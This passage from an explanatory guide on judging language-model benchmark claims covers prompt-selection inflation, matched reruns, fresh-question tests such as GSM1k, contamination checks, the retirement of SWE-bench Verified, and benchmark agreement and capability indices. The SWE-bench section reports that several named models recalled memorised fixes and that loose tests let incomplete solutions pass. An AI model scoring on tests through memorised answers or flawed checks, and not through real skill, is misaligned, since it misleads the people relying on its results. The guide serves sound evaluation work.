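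SIREN came within 0.2 points of the reference on average and gave the right verdict in 167 of the 176 cases, but the comparison favours SIREN because the reference uses the same weighting rule. That rule weights prompts so evenly that one scoring 40% gets only about 11% more weight than one scoring 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and a team that deploys its best prompt can reasonably expect to do better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the highest score and the reference can include this advantage as well as luck.

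Another of their methods gives a better estimate of the effect of luck. It picks the best prompt on one half of the questions, scores it on the other half and averages over ten splits. The resulting scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the highest score on all the questions. That gap is probably close to the real inflation, and less than the two points that ten independent prompts would produce on a mathematics test of this size. Podstawski found a similarly small effect after repeating one paper's practice of picking settings by their test scores, which raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average and 0.9 at most.

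Inflation of less than a point matters only when scores are close, as they are in many state-of-the-art claims. For GLM-4, one of the eleven models, the default prompt scored 25.5% on the mathematics questions. The best tuned prompt in one search scored 25.7% on all the questions, but the split-half method gave 24.8%, so the reported gain of 0.2 points was probably a loss of about 0.7 points.

### A procedure for rerunning the comparison

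A tester who has access to both models can guard against weak baselines and chance with the following steps:

1. **Write the plan first.** Fix the test questions, the marking rule, the list of prompts and settings to try, and the size of the lead that would count as an improvement. Include any strong alternative that users already have, such as the developer's instruction-tuned version of a base model.
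2. **Give both models the same budget.** Try the same prompts, numbers of examples and temperatures on each, with the same number of trials and the same number of attempts per question. Set the output limit high enough that neither model often runs out of room.
3. **Choose settings on development questions only.** Each model may end up with a different temperature or prompt, as Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend for temperature, because the search was the same for both. Freeze the choices before opening the test set.
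4. **Check the baseline against its official score.** If the two differ by more than about two standard errors on the same questions, look for the cause before measuring any gain. Log the full text that reaches the model, because some chat templates add an instruction that the tester did not write. Qwen2.5-Math's template does this when the tester leaves the system prompt empty.
5. **Run several seeds on the same hardware and software.** Ten is a sensible minimum for a test of 30 or 40 questions, and Hochlehnert and colleagues used three for MATH-500.
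6. **Mark the stored answers with two programs.** If the gain shrinks sharply under the second, read a sample of the answers on which the programs disagree. This needs no further model runs.
7. **Report a paired interval.** Take the average difference per question, plus and minus about two standard errors. If the interval includes zero, the test has not shown which model is better. If it excludes zero but includes leads too small to matter, say so.
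8. **Release the prompts, the settings, every model output and, for a new training method, the trained weights.** Say which scores are copied and from where. With the outputs for each question, a reader can compute b and c, apply another marking program and find out whether a low baseline came from the model or from the way someone ran it.

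## Testing whether the improvement carries over to other tasks

A matched rerun can show that a new model beats an old one on a particular benchmark, but announcements usually claim that the new model is better in general. If it is, it should also lead on tasks that nobody selected to favour it or trained it for, when both models run under the same protocol and neither has used data from those tasks.

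Developers rarely disclose all their training data, so testers can't confirm directly what a model was trained for. They can write new questions of the same kind, alter the old ones, or keep questions private to help show whether the model learned the old questions rather than the skill. They can also test it on many unrelated benchmarks to see whether the gain extends beyond one kind of task.

A benchmark may not measure the ability its name suggests. Construct validity is the match between a test and the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 35.2% compared it with others meant to measure something similar. The review omits benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

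Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people read its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. They also point out that AIME, a school mathematics exam, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high AIME score therefore does not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

### Fresh questions that match the old ones

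The most direct way to check a result on a single benchmark is to test the model on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 such problems modeled on GSM8K. Annotators working for the data company Scale AI saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed.

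A lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K means little if GSM1k is harder, so three checks compared their difficulty. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two models trained before GSM8K existed scored about the same on both sets.

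The most affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. On tests of this size, a model's scores on two equally hard sets can differ by about three points by chance, so consistent drops within a family are better evidence than a small drop for any one model.

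Overfitted models could still solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many problems as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong enough model learns to reason even if it has seen the test. As evidence, they point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and that the company is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination.

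The tester should judge a reported improvement by how the lead changes on fresh questions, because both models may score lower on them. The following scores are invented for illustration.

| Model | Old questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 78% | 77% |
| New model | 86% | 79% |
| Lead | 8 points | 2 points |

With 1,200 questions in each set, the lead shrinks by about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. About three quarters of the lead was specific to the old questions.

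Once test questions are published, later models can train on them. Scale AI committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so newer models may have trained on it. A benchmark can avoid this problem by continually adding dated questions, as LiveCodeBench does with programming problems, so that testers can use only those published after a model's training data ended. The 2024 Japanese medical exam was used to test o1-preview for the same reason.

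### Reworded and renumbered questions

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. They kept the answer options and their order unchanged and tested 34 models. Scores fell significantly on the paraphrases, but the models' ranking stayed relatively stable.

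This stability supports state-of-the-art claims less than it may seem to. The models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and paraphrasing is unlikely to reverse the order of models so far apart. But the top two averaged 87% and 86%, and models this close can swap places while the overall ranking stays stable.

Some researchers write benchmark problems as small programs that keep a problem's structure but generate new numbers every time, so that no model sees the same problem twice. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Srivastava and colleagues (2024) that used this method on MATH and found signs of substantial contamination, even in leading models. They also note that changing the numbers covers only a tiny part of the possible problems. A model that has learned the solution method for one template may still fail on a problem with a different structure.

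Altered questions can also be harder than the originals for reasons unrelated to memorization. A paraphrase may be less clear, and larger numbers make the arithmetic harder. The tester should therefore run the baseline on the altered questions too, which Chen and colleagues did not do with their rewritten MATH problems.

### How test questions reach the training data

Developers train models on large collections of web text, which can include test questions, answers, and discussions of both, so contamination can happen unintentionally. Many benchmarks also draw on existing public material. In Bean and colleagues' review, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources.

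Testers and developers can check for contamination in several ways, all of which can miss it or mislead.

| Check | Who can run it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training text for passages from the test | The developer | Misses paraphrases and translations |
| Measure how probable the model finds the exact test questions | Anyone with access to its probabilities | Ordinary wording is probable anyway |
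| Ask the model to reproduce a question or its solution | Anyone | A model can learn from a text without being able to recite it |
| Look for a canary string, a unique code placed in the benchmark's files | The developer, or outsiders by prompting | Misses copies without the code |
| Compare scores on questions with and without close matches in the training text | Anyone with that text | Questions with matches may be easier |
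| Compare scores on old and fresh questions | Anyone who can write fresh questions | The fresh questions may differ in difficulty |

The results of a text search depend on what counts as a match. Google, for example, got two very different counts for MedQA. Probabilities also give only a partial answer. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop further on GSM1k, but the squared rank correlation was 0.36, so other factors explain most of the variation in the drop.

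A large gap between a model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions can suggest memorization. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming problems. Models scored 32% to 62.5% higher on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. Common problems may also be easier to learn from general practice, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

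Checking the training data cannot detect overfitting by the research community. When a benchmark is popular, researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on it and drop the others. Bean and colleagues compare this to overusing a development set. The methods come to suit the benchmark even if no model was trained on its questions.

### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was a standard coding benchmark in model launch tables until early 2026. Each of its 500 problems gives the model a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it stood before the real fix. The model must change the code so that it passes hidden tests from the project. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and removed those that seemed unfair or too vague.

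On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision.

Many of the unsolved problems are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required an implementation detail that the description did not mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out.

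About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that had to rely on the descriptions would therefore be unlikely to score above 84%, and the record was only about three points lower.

The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that version 4.1 of Django, the software being fixed, had introduced this parameter.

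OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for 15 turns, adapting its approach to their replies. Because GPT-5 could see the real fix, another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment verbatim.

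The evidence shows that each of these models had seen some of the problems or their solutions, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the findings undermine small leads near the top of the ranking more than the large gains of earlier years. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, whose models tend to do well on this benchmark, but anyone can compare the published examples with the projects' public code.

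OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but retracted the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, at least 8 to 14 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so loose that incomplete solutions pass, but by OpenAI's counts there are too few of these to account for all of those points. The model must also have passed tasks with hidden or misleading requirements, by guessing well or by remembering the solution.

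Ganhotra objects that OpenAI did not publish either audit's verdicts on individual tasks. With those verdicts, outsiders could recompute each model's score on only the tasks judged sound and see whether a model's lead remains.

### What private test sets protect against

Bean and colleagues recommend that every benchmark keep some questions private, because questions that never appear online can't enter a model's training data by accident. But testing a closed model through its interface still sends the private questions to its developer. Scale AI assumed that developers would not train on the GSM1k problems they received this way, and held back a few extra problems in case some leaked.

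A private test set rules out memorized answers, but it does not show that a model has improved generally, because developers can still train on similar questions. OpenAI, for example, trained o3 on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

A private test is much more convincing when an independent organization runs it on several developers' models. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reports a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The announcement includes no other company's models and does not describe how OpenAI built or checked the benchmark. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI improved the model with the benchmark in mind.

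### How much separate benchmarks agree

Gains on ten benchmarks are weaker evidence that an improvement carries over to other tasks if the benchmarks measure much the same thing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. These correlations are partly due to models improving over time, since almost any benchmark with results from 2019 to 2025 will rank the newest models above the oldest.

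Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept agree with each other more than other benchmarks do. For abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, they often did not. Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or marking by a language model, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept.

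A few benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they were designed to measure. BBQ is meant to detect bias, but its accuracy scores rank models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other tests of bias do. For example, one question is who is strong when the text says only that Maria and John often go to the gym. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model can answer "John" because of either bias or poor reasoning.

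The study also shows that protocol can distort this kind of comparison. On four benchmarks with free-form answers and exact-match scoring, its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25 with HELM's, compared with 0.74 on ten other benchmarks the two shared. Desai and colleagues attribute the low correlation to their use of zero-shot prompts, since HELM used few-shot ones. They excluded the four benchmarks from their main analysis.

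Someone checking for general improvement should pick benchmarks that differ in subject, source and answer format, because results from five multiple-choice exams in different subjects may mostly repeat the same evidence.

### Combining many benchmarks into one index

No single benchmark covers all the models that people want to compare. Old models score near zero on hard tests, and new ones score near 100% on easy tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, into one scale. This is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that each model has one capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

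expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly the expected score rises with capability. A program starts with the same values for every model and every benchmark, then adjusts them until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

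On this scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year. The published index uses different units, which set GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

A general improvement and a jump on one benchmark look different in such data. The table compares an old model, with a capability of 2, to two new models on four invented benchmarks with a slope of 2 and difficulties of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. One new model improves generally, to a capability of 2.5, and the other improves only on benchmark Q.

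| Benchmark | Old model | New model, general gain | New model, gain on Q only | Expected score for the Q-only model | Real minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 88% | 73% | 80% | −7 |
| Q | 50% | 73% | 73% | 59% | +14 |
| R | 27% | 50% | 27% | 35% | −8 |
| S | 12% | 27% | 12% | 16% | −4 |

Both new models gain 23 points on Q, so a reader of an announcement that reported only this benchmark could not tell them apart. Using all four benchmarks, the program estimates the Q-only model's capability at about 2.18. The model scores well above what this estimate predicts on Q and below what it predicts on the other three, which is the sign of a specialized gain.

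The Q-only model's index score also rises by 0.18, slightly more than the gap between o3 and GPT-5 at high effort. Four scores are the minimum that Epoch AI accepts, and one inflated score would matter much less among thirty.

Ho and colleagues found this pattern in real scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. A higher score than predicted could also come from contamination or a better harness, and the index can't distinguish between these causes.

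The index also has the problems of the scores it uses. Some of these scores come from developers' own reports, and developers may have selected them to flatter the model. To reduce this bias, Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. It also warns that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, and that some evidence suggests those who release their models' weights optimize more aggressively.

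### What remains after the common factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how much of the variation in models' benchmark scores a single capability leaves unexplained. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most of the differences between models, then a second sum, independent of the first, that captures the most of what remains.

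In Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores, the first principal component accounted for about half the variation. It gave positive weight to all the benchmarks that contributed most, so it measures something like general ability. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Its weights were positive for tasks in which a model operates a computer or works as an agent, and negative for video, vision and very hard mathematics. Five Claude models scored highest on it and five OpenAI models lowest, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Epoch AI estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the first component look stronger than it is.

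Other analyses have found different factor structures. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that one 2023 study found a single general factor and another found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling).

The common factor has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve each of them because customers want them all. In either world, a new model would lead on nineteen benchmarks at once, but only in the deep world would its lead extend to a twentieth task that the developer had not worked on.

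Epoch AI considers Claudiness a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would check whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of an unusual skill correlate with the common factor. But outsiders don't know which skills are unusual for a model, because they don't know what it was trained on. A launch table that shows gains on every benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model has improved on the tasks developers work on, but weaker evidence that it has improved on other tasks.

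### What rankings can support

An inflated score does not always produce a wrong ranking. Hardt argues that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of machine learning benchmarks. His evidence comes largely from image recognition. A model's accuracy changes from one dataset to another, even between similar ones, but the order of models mostly stays the same. Researchers built ImageNot to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

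By this argument, a benchmark can support the claim that one model is better than another even if it can't support the claim that the model solves 90% of such problems in practice. Similarly, in the paraphrase study, scores were lower but the models' ranking was fairly stable.

Hardt thinks the argument is weaker for language models. Image models in the ImageNet era trained on the same data, but developers of language models choose their own, so a worse model may score higher because it trained on more material like the test. Combining many tasks into one ranking adds another problem, because adding weak models can change the order at the top. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarizes his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

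Hardt's group proposes to fix this by giving every model the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned 61 models on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. The share of variation explained by the main component also rose, from 70% to 86%.

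This suggests that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from unequal preparation, and that models differ mainly in one general quality once they have had the same practice. But fine-tuning also teaches every model the answer format, so some of the new agreement may come from fewer formatting failures. The largest models tested had 14 billion weights, and outsiders can rarely fine-tune the leading closed models. The result therefore supports using the method to choose a small model to adapt, but it is weaker evidence about the benchmark tables published at model launches.

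### When benchmark training transfers

Training on benchmark data can improve a model generally. In early instruction tuning, researchers rewrote the training sets of many public benchmarks as requests with answers, fine-tuned a model on the mixture, and tested it on types of tasks they had left out. T0, the model that Liu and colleagues started from, was trained this way and did well on tasks outside the mixture.

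Much of what transferred was probably the ability to do what a prompt asks, which fits Bondielli and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models. Gaining that ability is still a general improvement, because nearly every use of a model depends on it.

Training on one narrow benchmark seems to transfer less, since the gains in Chen and colleagues' mathematics experiments shrank on less similar problems. The variety of the training tasks may explain the difference, though the two cases also differ in their models and training methods. A developer who tuned on a benchmark can test for transfer by reporting results for both the tuned and untuned models on kinds of task kept out of training.

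### Matching the pattern to the conclusion

The table assumes that the tester has run both models and that the differences are larger than chance would produce.

| What the tester observes | What it permits the tester to conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The gain vanishes under an equal protocol | The setup produced the announced gain | Whether a setup better suited to the new model would restore a lead |
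| The gain appears only on the benchmark the developer tuned for | The new model is better at that kind of question | Whether the same tuning would lift the old model as much |
| The gain shrinks sharply on fresh or altered questions | Much of the lead was specific to the old questions | Whether the new questions are harder for other reasons |
| The gain holds on fresh questions of the same kind | The model has improved at this kind of task, and memorized answers do not explain the lead | Whether it improved at anything else |
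| The gain holds across unrelated benchmarks that the developer chose | The model has improved on many of the tasks developers work on | Whether each gain needed its own training |
| The gain holds across unrelated tasks that outsiders chose and kept private | The new model is probably better in general | How large the gain will be on a particular user's work |
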